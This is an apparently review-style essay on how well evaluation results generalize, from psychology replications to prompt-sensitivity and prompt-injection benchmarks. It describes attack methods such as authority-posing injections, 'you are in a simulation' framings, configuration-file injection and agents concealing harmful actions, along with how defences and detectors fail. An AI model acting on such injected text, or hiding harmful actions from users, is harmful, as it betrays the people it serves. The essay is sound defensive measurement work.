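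The hypothesis about prejudice shows how a detail of wording can matter. The original questionnaire asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they couldn't prevent, and most agreed. Across the other teams' questions, the average effect was close to zero. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers like "sometimes" made it easier to say yes to the original questions.

Independent researchers rated each set of materials, and removing the 18 lowest-rated sets left the conclusions much the same, so badly written studies from some teams probably don't explain them. Better-rated materials did tend to produce larger effects in the predicted direction. Some teams were not generally better than others at finding effects, since which team wrote the materials had no detectable influence on the results.

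The coordinators recruited the teams through their own professional contacts and limited them to simple online studies of five minutes or less. Both restrictions probably made the materials more alike. But each team also chose its own way of measuring the outcome, so the spread in results reflects more than changes in scenario or wording. The closest parallel for prompt injection would be fifteen companies each building its own agent for the same job, with different tools as well as different system prompts.

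Before seeing any results, 141 scientists predicted them from the materials. Their average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects, and the mean forecast was 0.25, close to the actual mean of 0.31. But the forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.10 across the 64 designs, compared with 0.56 for the results. Averaging many people's guesses reduces the variation, so individual forecasters may have expected more of it. Much of the accuracy also came from telling the hypotheses apart, and forecasts were less predictive, though still somewhat useful, among designs for the same hypothesis. Security experts might likewise guess which system prompts are riskier but badly underestimate how much riskier they are, which is a good reason to measure how much risk varies between prompts.

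### One video, many laboratories

Research on verbal overshadowing also had this problem, despite large samples and careful repetition. Verbal overshadowing is the finding that describing a face in words can make it harder to recognize afterwards. In the original experiment, participants watched a video of a crime, then either described the criminal or listed US states and their capitals. Later, everyone tried to pick the criminal out of a line-up. In 2014, 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants and reported a robust effect.

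The additional laboratories provided more participants, but they all used the same video, with the same criminal and the same line-up. *The Generalizability Crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) argues that the replication therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, about this face in this video followed by this line-up. Other faces might show no effect, or the reverse.

Yarkoni re-estimated the effect with an extra term for variation in everything the experiment held constant but its conclusion was meant to cover, such as the choice of video. One video provides no information about how much the effect varies between videos, so he tried several assumed values. With the term at zero, the result looked as precise as the published one. As he raised it, the uncertainty grew until the data were compatible with no effect.

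Suppose, for illustration, that in an experiment with one video, describing the face lowers correct identifications by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points from the sampling of participants. The usual 95% range is a drop of about 11 to 19 points. If the true effect varies from video to video with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for videos in general is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2 points, and the range runs from a drop of 35 points to a rise of 5. If the researchers had divided the same participants among 20 videos, the standard error would have been about √(2² + 10²/20) = 3 points, and the range a drop of 9 to 21 points.

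Verbal overshadowing may well be a general effect, since this argument concerns only what one video can establish. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, a computer modeling study, notes that several experiments that tested each participant over multiple trials replicated well. It also finds that testing people on a single trial gives noisy results, because individual items differ. The experiments with multiple trials are better evidence for verbal overshadowing than the large replication.

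Yarkoni's article drew dozens of published commentaries. One of them, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that the "universe of operationalizations is impossible to define". An operationalization is a concrete procedure used to study an abstract idea, such as a video and a line-up used to study memory of faces. If researchers can't say which procedures belong to the universe, they can't sample from it or interpret its variance. The commentary also denies that a psychological concept is just the collection of procedures used to study it, and holds that psychology already has established ways to evaluate generality, by trying to confirm or falsify theories.

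This makes it seriously difficult to estimate the variance exactly, but it does not make the one-video result more credible. An analysis that leaves the variance out in effect sets it to zero, which is also an assumption about the undefined population. Braver and Braver (2022) welcomed the concern about generality but saw no cause for pessimism, because they thought researchers could make progress by improving designs in small ways and combining studies.

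In a blog post titled *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Yarkoni almost completely but thought that even a narrow conclusion can be too strong. Someone who rolls a die ten times and gets three sixes has learned almost nothing about that die, let alone about dice in general. Similarly, an evaluator who runs ten attacks against one system prompt learns little about how robust that prompt is, and even less about other prompts.

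### What carries over to prompts

The lesson about design applies to prompt injection tests, but the effect sizes do not. A Cohen's *d* from a survey of American adults cannot be converted into an attack success rate, and language models could be more or less sensitive to their materials than people are.

Models are far easier than people to test on many materials. Landy and colleagues needed some 15,000 participants for 64 sets of materials because each person could complete only a few short studies. An evaluator can run 50 attacks in each of 64 deployment contexts with 3,200 runs, only slightly more than the 3,000 attacks that the earlier example used on three templates. A person who has described one face and then seen a line-up knows what to expect from the next video, whereas a model can start every run with no memory of the previous one. The evaluator can therefore test every model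 and every defence in every context, which makes matched comparisons much easier than with people.

The population of system prompts is also easier to define than the population of ways to study trust, which nobody can list in full. System prompts in use are actual texts, and a company can list its own. Other companies' prompts are harder to obtain, but this does little to make the population harder to define.

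Some security claims may need less sampling. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), another reply to Yarkoni, argues that generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that collecting more settings cannot replace them. If a defence removes an agent's ability to send money, and the restriction works as designed, then injected text cannot make the agent send money under any system prompt, and no sample of prompts is needed to establish this. A defence that relies on training or extra instructions has no comparable guarantee, because its effect depends on how the model responds to the whole context.

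Testing many contexts on one model also doesn't show how other models would behave. In the psychologists' terms, an evaluator who tests one model with a thousand system prompts has a thousand stimuli and one participant. That suits a customer who has already chosen the model, but it is weak evidence for claims about language models in general.

Even when tests are easy to run, varied materials are still hard to produce. Landy and colleagues got their variety from fifteen teams who worked without seeing one another's designs. An evaluator is unlikely to get the same variety by having a program reword one prompt a thousand times.

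## How much do model results change with prompt wording and format?

If language models responded only to a prompt's meaning, evaluators could ignore its wording and layout. Researchers have studied how much wording and layout affect results since at least 2021, mostly using ordinary classification, arithmetic and reading tests that involve no attacker.

Studies of prompt sensitivity test three kinds of change. Layout changes affect capitals, spacing, punctuation and the order of worked examples. Paraphrases keep the meaning but use different words. Content changes give the model different instructions, or a different role, tool or situation. A deployed system usually differs from a benchmark in all three ways.

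### Results from 2021 to 2024

Early work used few-shot prompts and models such as GPT-3. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the same examples could take a model from nearly the best known performance to random guessing. This happened at every model size, and a good order for one model was not reliably good for another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that changing only the order could shift GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

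*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that the largest GPT-3 model, given four worked examples, sorted news articles into topics with an average accuracy of 61.0% and a standard deviation of 10.9 points across different choices of examples. The paper also proposed a correction that estimates how much the prompt biases the model toward each answer and removes that bias. The correction raised the average to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points. Most of the variation had therefore come from examples that pushed the model toward certain labels, rather than from changes in its ability to tell the articles apart.

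Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout, such as the capitalization of a label or the punctuation after it. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

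The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tried, so it isn't directly comparable with *τ*, the standard deviation between templates. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected gap among ten formats is about 3.1 standard deviations. A gap of 7.5 points then corresponds to a *τ* of about 2.4 points, which is modest on a typical task but can still change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

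*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who ran 6.5 million test cases on 20 models and 39 tasks. They found that rewording the instructions also changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Ball and colleagues compared all three kinds of change in counting experiments on GPT-4. With lists of 20 items, asking the question after the list, in slightly different words, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it from 48.2% to 29.6%, although the arithmetic was the same.

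They also increased the counted word's share of the list from half to about 70%. This lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 30.8% on lists of 20 items, but raised it from 12.4% to 19.0% on lists of 30. Testing only the shorter lists would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about whether accuracy would rise or fall on the longer ones.

### How much of the variation came from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests either take the permitted option with the highest probability as the model's answer or search the output for an exact string, rather than judging the full answer. Both methods can miss a correct answer that the model expresses in a different form. How often this happens depends on the template, so scores can change between templates even when the model's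 ability doesn't.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, then marked the answers again using a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 had ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method. Its standard deviation fell from 28 points under that method to 0.5 points with the model as judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

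A judge model isn't essential. For mathematics problems, software that recognized equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

This is a serious objection to the figures from Sclar and colleagues, who mostly used the probability method. When they matched the start of the model's written answer, the gaps were even larger, but that method is rigid too. The objection is weaker against the counting results, because GPT-4 wrote out its answers and a wrong count is wrong under any reasonable marking scheme.

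Individual answers can also change while average scores stay stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The outcome varied by template for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The models ran with settings meant to make their output deterministic, so randomness probably explains little of this variation. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates barely matter, which is fair for a benchmark's average score but less reassuring to someone who cares about particular failures.

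This problem affects some prompt injection tests more than others. AgentDojo checks what the agent did to the simulated environment, so the wording of its reply doesn't matter. InjecAgent excludes malformed outputs from its headline rate, so a system prompt that produces more of them could change the rate without changing the model's resistance. This may explain part of the large differences in results between InjecAgent's two prompts.

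### Smaller effects in newer models

Some recent tests find that changing the prompt has almost no effect. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One condition had no system prompt, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third told the model to reply with only a single letter. In that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, statistical tests showed that the conditions were equivalent within 2 percentage points.

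Scores this high leave little room for variation, but that can't fully explain the small differences, because two small models that scored around 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points. Ku's shorter test shows that noise can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt. On its 77 questions, one of these small models went from 53.2% to 70.1% between prompts, a statistically significant difference that disappeared on the larger set.

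Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Brittlebench* when they altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original question to the worst altered version.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
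|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

These figures measure the drop to the worst version, so a typical change would do less damage. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues note, may have standardized the language. This may have made them unusually easy to read, so human rewording could have a larger effect. Even so, padding a prompt with quotation marks or blank lines did much less harm to the two commercial models than to the Llama models, while damaged words hurt all four.

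Reasoning does not reliably prevent the losses caused by damaged words. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard typos, the largest loss of any leading model tested. The comparison used only 100 questions per task. Typos are common in users' messages but presumably rare in system prompts, so these results matter more for testing user requests than for choosing templates.

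The effect of layout is clearest in multiple-choice questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 formats, combining four ways of labelling the options with four kinds of punctuation and three separators. Accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% for GPT-5.2 mini and from 57.2% to 61.4% for the smaller GPT-5.2 nano, and mini scored higher than nano in every format. The accuracy of LLaVA-OV, an older open model, differed by nearly 50 points between two formats, and its rank rose from second-lowest to first among the models compared.

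Part of the cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into the units a model processes. In some formats it joins an option's letter to the bracket beside it, so the letter is not a separate unit. Several models became less accurate when this happened. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer kept the letters separate in every format, varied least.

For 48 formats, a gap of 4.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with about 2.4 in the typical result from 2023. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it fits an earlier finding. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that He and colleagues compared plain text with formats such as Markdown and JSON and found smaller effects on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

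### Changes to the content

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared minor and substantial prompt changes in an experiment on creativity. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggested uses for a plastic bottle, and each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between models accounted for 41%.

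Nearly all of the prompt effect on originality came from changes in content. Ideas were more original when the prompt told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, suggested fields to draw on, or listed what to avoid. Paraphrasing the prompt, adding a formatting rule, reordering the information or adding deliberate typos left originality about the same. The 36% therefore depends on which ten prompts the researchers chose. Ten paraphrases would probably have given a share close to zero, and ten personas perhaps a share above 36%.

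The effect also depended on what the researchers measured and which model they tested. Prompts explained only 4% of the variance in the *number* of ideas, even though the rule against titles and colons lowered that number. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality under the persona prompt but as low as eleventh under others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. One everyday object is a narrow basis for conclusions about creativity, but the effects of rewording the prompt and changing its instructions differed greatly in size.

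Researchers can also change the content by accident. GSM-Symbolic made 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems, using new names and numbers. It reported that models did worse on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeated the test on 20 open models, treating the problems as a random factor, and found a statistically significant change in only eight of the models.

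The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. After the re-analysis allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the significant change also disappeared under all four alternative prompt formats, so whether a model appeared sensitive to new versions depended on the template used to test it. These results don't rule out an effect, since 100 base problems may be too few to detect a small one. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

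The results are less clear for tests of misaligned behaviour. A five-day project in 2026 rewrote a few prompts in 26 ways and tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at harmful persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The effects of rewriting were not consistently smaller for more capable models or for shallower changes. In the sycophancy test, rewriting changed almost all the models' scores more than rerunning the original prompt did, and presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy.

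The design could detect only very large effects. The honesty and persuasion tests each had two base prompts, and the researchers ran each variation four times on each prompt. Eight yes-or-no outcomes can have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, not counting how much results might differ on other base prompts. The absence of a trend is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter in these tests.

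The evidence that content matters is stronger for agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, mostly on requests from users trying to get around the rules, and found that adding a few sentences to the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that edits to meaning did more harm than edits to surface form, but they selected edits likely to do harm, so their figures don't describe typical prompts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, notes that newer models depend less on carefully made examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, conversation structure, the requested output format and the available tools.

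For current commercial models, layout usually matters little. Rewording the prompt matters for some models and settings, and changing the instructions or the situation can matter a great deal. An evaluator who varies only layout and wording is likely to underestimate how much results differ between real deployments.

### Why stable accuracy does not mean a stable attack success rate

A change in prompt wording that barely affects accuracy could still cause a large proportional change in how often prompt injections succeed, because successful attacks may be rare. Suppose a model's tendency toward a behaviour varies from run to run along a normal curve, and the behaviour occurs whenever the tendency passes a threshold. Now suppose a new system prompt raises the tendency by 0.3 standard deviations on every run. The table shows how much more often the behaviour occurs, depending on how common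 it was before.

| Rate before | Rate after | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.8% | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.16 | 2.6 |

The change in percentage points is largest in the middle of the scale and smallest near the ends, where even a small difference in points can reflect a sizeable change. For example, an attack success rate that rises from 1% to 2.1% means about twice as many successful attacks. The exact ratios assume a normal distribution, and the actual distribution may not be normal, but small differences can still be important for any rate close to 0% or 100%.

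In the law school results, for example, a margin of 2 points is wide compared with GPT-5's error rate, which was only 1.2% without a system prompt. If another prompt raised that rate to 3.2%, the errors would nearly triple, but the scores would still be within 2 points of each other. In the model above, a shift of that size would move a rate of 50% to about 66%. Ku measured much smaller differences, so the prompts probably did not have such an effect. But a similar margin would be far too wide for a defence that claims to stop 99% of attacks.

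Accuracy on reasoning problems also differs from injection robustness because it depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem, not on whose instructions it follows. For example, a system prompt that tells an assistant to carry out requests found in incoming email might make it far easier to attack without changing its arithmetic.

Two prompts with the same average score can fail in different cases. Hua and colleagues showed this for ordinary questions using human marking. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed under one system prompt and a different 10 succeed under another, both prompts have an attack success rate of 1%. If a developer fixed only the failures found under the first prompt, the system would still be vulnerable to all 10 attacks that succeeded under the second.

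## Do injection results carry over from one application to another?

To measure how much attack success rates vary between applications, researchers have to run the same attacks in several applications, because accuracy figures can't show this variation. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* with 37 applications, 185 injected tasks (things an attacker might want the model to do) and 21 attack instructions (wordings meant to make the model do them). Crossing the three gives 143,745 combinations.

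### System prompts from real chatbots

Seven of the 37 applications are language tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection, such as spam detection, with one user input each. The other 30 use system prompts from GPTs, custom chatbots that users build on top of ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public collection of more than 200, which includes prompts for a maths tutor and an anime girlfriend. To avoid harming anyone, they ran the prompts themselves, without tools, instead of attacking the live chatbots, so they tested real system prompts but not finished products.

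The table gives average attack success rates. Those for Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini come from weighting the published breakdown by type of attack.

| Model | Seven laboratory tasks | 30 real system prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.9% | 32.0% | 2.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 22.5% | 34.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 19.6% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.6% | 28.3% | 4.3 |

The laboratory tasks underestimated attack success rates for every model, but by different factors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini looked equally resistant on these tasks, but with real system prompts, attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5-mini. Mixtral was about twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 in the laboratory but only slightly more vulnerable with real prompts. The laboratory figures would therefore have been little help in choosing a model.

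The real prompts also differed from one another. On GPT-5-mini, the most vulnerable real prompt had a rate of 41.3%, compared with 13.5% for the most vulnerable laboratory task. If rates follow a normal distribution, the highest of 30 should lie about two standard deviations above the mean, which puts *τ*, the standard deviation between prompts, at roughly 6 points. A 95% prediction interval for one more prompt from the same collection would run from about 15% to 42%. For Llama 3, whose most vulnerable prompt reached 66%, the same calculation gives a *τ* of about 17 points. These estimates are crude because each relies on a single extreme value, but trial noise contributes little to them, since each prompt faced 3,885 attacks.

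Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to how open-ended the applications are. The anime girlfriend has no fixed topic and accepts almost any request, so an injected question about electric car sales looks like another request from the user. Attacks on it succeeded about 63% of the time, compared with about 6% for the spam detector, which is only allowed to answer "spam" or "not spam". One of the real prompts, which converts programming commands into a fixed format, also had a low rate. This suggests that the breadth of the task matters more than whether a researcher or a developer wrote the prompt, so a company with a single-purpose assistant might be closer to the laboratory figure. However, the real prompts were also much longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of breadth.

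Part of the gap may come from the definition of success. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the response as relevant to the injected task and not a refusal. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not consider it a security failure when the chatbot answers a harmless off-topic question. But the gap also appears for harmful requests. With simple attack wordings, these succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 13.0% of cases under real prompts and 4.3% in laboratory tasks.

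An older test had the opposite result. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) tried existing attack techniques on ten commercial applications, repeating each attack five times, and most of the attacks failed. In one apparent success, a coding assistant produced the requested phrase inside a snippet of web page code, but it may have been working as intended. The attacks and models are now very old. Still, the finding is compatible with the newer one, because a commercial product surrounds its system prompt with other software that can block an attack or spoil its output.

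### A competition with 41 scenarios

For agents with tools, the largest body of evidence comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, each with a user's request, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the agent to take. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

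Overall success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers left out four scenarios from a pilot round, so these rates cover the remaining 37. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on computer-using agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini's rate was 16.2% when it used a computer and 8.9% when it called tools, so its overall rate depends heavily on what share of the attempts targeted computer use.

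Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, its 0.5% average attack success rate would correspond to about 1.4% in the other 13 scenarios. Each scenario would also have had about 320 attempts, and 320 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%, so the model may still be vulnerable in the 24 scenarios where no attack succeeded.

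Successful attacks often carried over between scenarios. The largest group of near-identical attacks, 63 from a single participant, told the agent that it was inside a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Four other groups each worked in three to eight scenarios. An attacker can therefore reuse a good idea with small changes, but these counts don't measure how often it works in each scenario, because a scenario counts after one success against any model. More general strategies carried over less well. Only one ranked among the three most successful in more than one setting.

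This makes failed attacks weaker evidence than successful ones. An attack that succeeds in one application gives some reason to expect trouble in another, but even a thousand failures may only mean that nobody has found an attack that works yet, or that this application happens to resist attacks that would work elsewhere.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against using their absolute rates to measure security in deployment. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organizers also asked providers to switch off additional filters. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity, and the agent had only one turn to fall for each attack.

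They also suspect that realism lowered some of the rates. The coding scenarios, built from transcripts of real coding sessions, had the lowest success rate of the three settings, perhaps because they resembled the models' safety training. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, though, real material raised the rate. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the rate in deployment by multiplying a benchmark rate by a standard factor.

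*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, breaks results down further, by individual task. It averages attack success over 26,220 undefended runs on up to 19 models and highlights tasks where attacks succeed at least 40% of the time. On one security task, they succeeded 14.6% of the time. Each task has between 314 and 742 runs, from 12 to 19 models, and an attack can run only on tasks that expose the injection points it needs. As *INFUSE* acknowledges, some of the differences between tasks may therefore reflect which models and attacks were used on each.

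### Defences outside their original tests

A defence could be useful even if the baseline rate varies, as long as it removes a similar share of successful attacks everywhere. Cui and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with one injected task from each of 37 categories. The next table shows attack success rates for six of their defences.

| Defence | Laboratory tasks | Real system prompts |
|---|---|---|
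| None | 14.9% | 33.4% |
| Rewording the input with another model | 10.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra instruction to ignore unrelated requests | 8.2% | 28.1% |
| Datamarking (a special character between the words of untrusted text) | 4.2% | 23.6% |
| SecAlign (additional training) | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| StruQ (additional training) | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Encoding untrusted text | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Datamarking removed 72% of successful attacks in the laboratory tasks but only 29% with real prompts. SecAlign did slightly better than StruQ in the laboratory but much worse with real prompts, so the better choice depends on which applications the evaluator tests. Some defences, such as StruQ, do carry over. Encoding had the best results, but Llama 3 often couldn't decode the text, so the application stopped being useful.

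In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 13 datasets with the same model, the small open Qwen3-4B, and the same types of attack. The table shows how often the Combined attack, a fixed mixture of well-known tricks, succeeded on five of the datasets. PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors that block suspicious text, and SecAlign++ is a specially trained model.

| Dataset | No defence | PromptGuard | PIGuard | SecAlign++ |
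|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage (SQuAD v2) | 97% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Questions answered from retrieved documents (NQ) | 68% | 21% | 23% | 5% |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 59% | 59% | 43% | 3% |
| Summarizing news stories | 86% | 46% | 36% | 37% |
| Summarizing government reports | 89% | 83% | 72% | 6% |

PromptGuard stopped every attack on short passages but none on passage retrieval. Its average attack success rate across all 13 datasets was 25%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Text length seems to be part of the reason, since the rate was at most 3% on the four datasets with the shortest texts and at least 25% on all six with long texts. SecAlign++ varied less, but its 37% rate on news stories was more than three times its next-highest, and testing on the other 12 datasets would not have predicted it.

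Results also shifted between existing benchmarks. PromptArmor, a detector, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 6%, but on SEP, a test of general tasks, only from 72% to 69%. DataSentinel, another detector, cut it from 44% to zero on Open-Prompt-Injection but only from 42% to 32% on AgentDojo. The model and the attack also changed between these benchmarks, so the 13 datasets are cleaner evidence. Attacks may also fail because the agent has become less able to complete tasks in general. With SecAlign++, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 19% of users' tasks, down from 52%.

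Robustness also depends on how the attacker's goal relates to the user's task. If the user wants an answer from a set of documents, an attacker can plant false information in them without including any instruction. In that situation, SecAlign++ let 58% of attacks through, compared with 81% without a defence. Most of the other defences that left the application usable did worse than SecAlign++.

Geng and colleagues also tested undefended commercial models on SQuAD v2, using the attacker's request with no tricks added. This succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31% of cases. In the competition, people trying to win prize money succeeded against the same model in 1.0% of attempts. Neither figure alone describes how robust the model is, because the tests define success differently. In *PIArena*, an attack succeeds if the answer contains a phishing link or a fake error message, while the competition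 usually required the model to take a harmful action and conceal it.

### Longer documents and stronger attacks

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind Open-Prompt-Injection, reports an even larger change. It tests four tasks on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens: reviewing papers, screening résumés, reviewing code and summarizing email. Three defences let through at most 1% of attacks on Open-Prompt-Injection, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but on LongPIBench one let through 45%, another 78% and the third 91%.

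The attack probably changed along with the document length, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from length. *LongPIBench* states that all the benchmarks in the comparison faced the Combined attack, but its figures for the long documents equal the four-task averages it reports elsewhere for a stronger attack, in which the injected text poses as a message from someone in authority. Length does seem to matter. A separate, controlled test found that adding harmless text had an effect, and MetaSecAlign 8B, the defence with the 78% average, failed every time on paper reviews even under the Combined attack.

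The choice of attack also changed how much the four tasks differed. The next table gives success rates against GPT-4o without any defence.

| Task | No attack | Combined attack | Posing as an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 2% | 56% | 82% |
| Résumé screening | 5% | 18% | 76% |
| Email summary | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Code review | 27% | 34% | 89% |

Under the Combined attack, email summaries look almost safe but paper reviews do not. Posing as an authority, the stronger attack, worked on all four tasks. An evaluator who used only the Combined attack would have overestimated the differences between tasks and wrongly concluded that the email application didn't need protection. The code review results also need a baseline. GPT-4o approved 34% of the changes under the Combined attack, but it approved 27% with no attack, so most of the 34% was probably ordinary approval.

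### Detectors in new applications

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained linear probes for six open models and tested how well the probes transfer between AgentDojo's four environments. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to flag tool outputs that contain an injection. One test used new tasks in environments the probes had been trained on. In the other, the probes were trained on two environments and tested on the remaining two, where the tools, data and tasks were all new.

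The probes transferred almost perfectly by the usual measure, AUROC, which was between 0.97 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random attacked case a higher score than a random harmless one. But a classifier with no access to the model, using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the text, scored 0.91 to 0.96 in new environments. In every AgentDojo environment, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer. A detector can therefore appear to generalize because the "new" applications share these patterns. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in an unattacked run, the standard probes flagged 70% of the harmless moments in new environments.

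Adding such matched harmless cases to the training data fixed most of the false alarms, lowering their rate to 6% in new environments. Detection carried over less well. The improved probes flagged 96% of attacks written as plain text in familiar environments and 58% in new ones. Of the attacks that had fooled the agent, they caught 95% in familiar environments and 82% in new ones. The agent ignored most of the missed attacks anyway, which makes the drop to 58% less alarming.

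The best detector in a new environment depended on how the operator set the alarm threshold. With a threshold carried over from the training environments, the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks, the standard probe 80%, and a simple filter that reads only the text 38%. With a threshold set on ordinary traffic from the new environment, the improved probe caught 74% and the other two 87% each. A company can reset the threshold this way without any examples of attacks, but published detection rates may not come with a note that this is needed.

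Even these new applications shared one system prompt across all of the roughly 23,000 runs per model. The software that Kale and Vishwanath reused refers to four system prompts by name but defines only the default, and AgentDojo uses the default when it doesn't recognize a name.

### When rewording made no difference

Some changes, such as rewording the attack, have had little effect. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, attacked AI agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub, using real workflows in temporary repositories. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of the attacker's text for each of two attacks in each of two places. All 20 paraphrases in one place succeeded and all 20 in the other failed, as the original wordings had.

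The same text was placed either in a configuration file, which the agent's software loads as trusted guidance from the project's owner, or in the description that accompanies a proposed change. In the notation *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), text in the configuration file becomes part of *s*, the trusted instruction, even if an outsider wrote it. Across seven models and two attacks, the attack worked only in the configuration file in 10 of 14 comparisons and in both places in the other four. Two more models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the attacks in both places. Sakib and colleagues also found that moving identical text changed the results.

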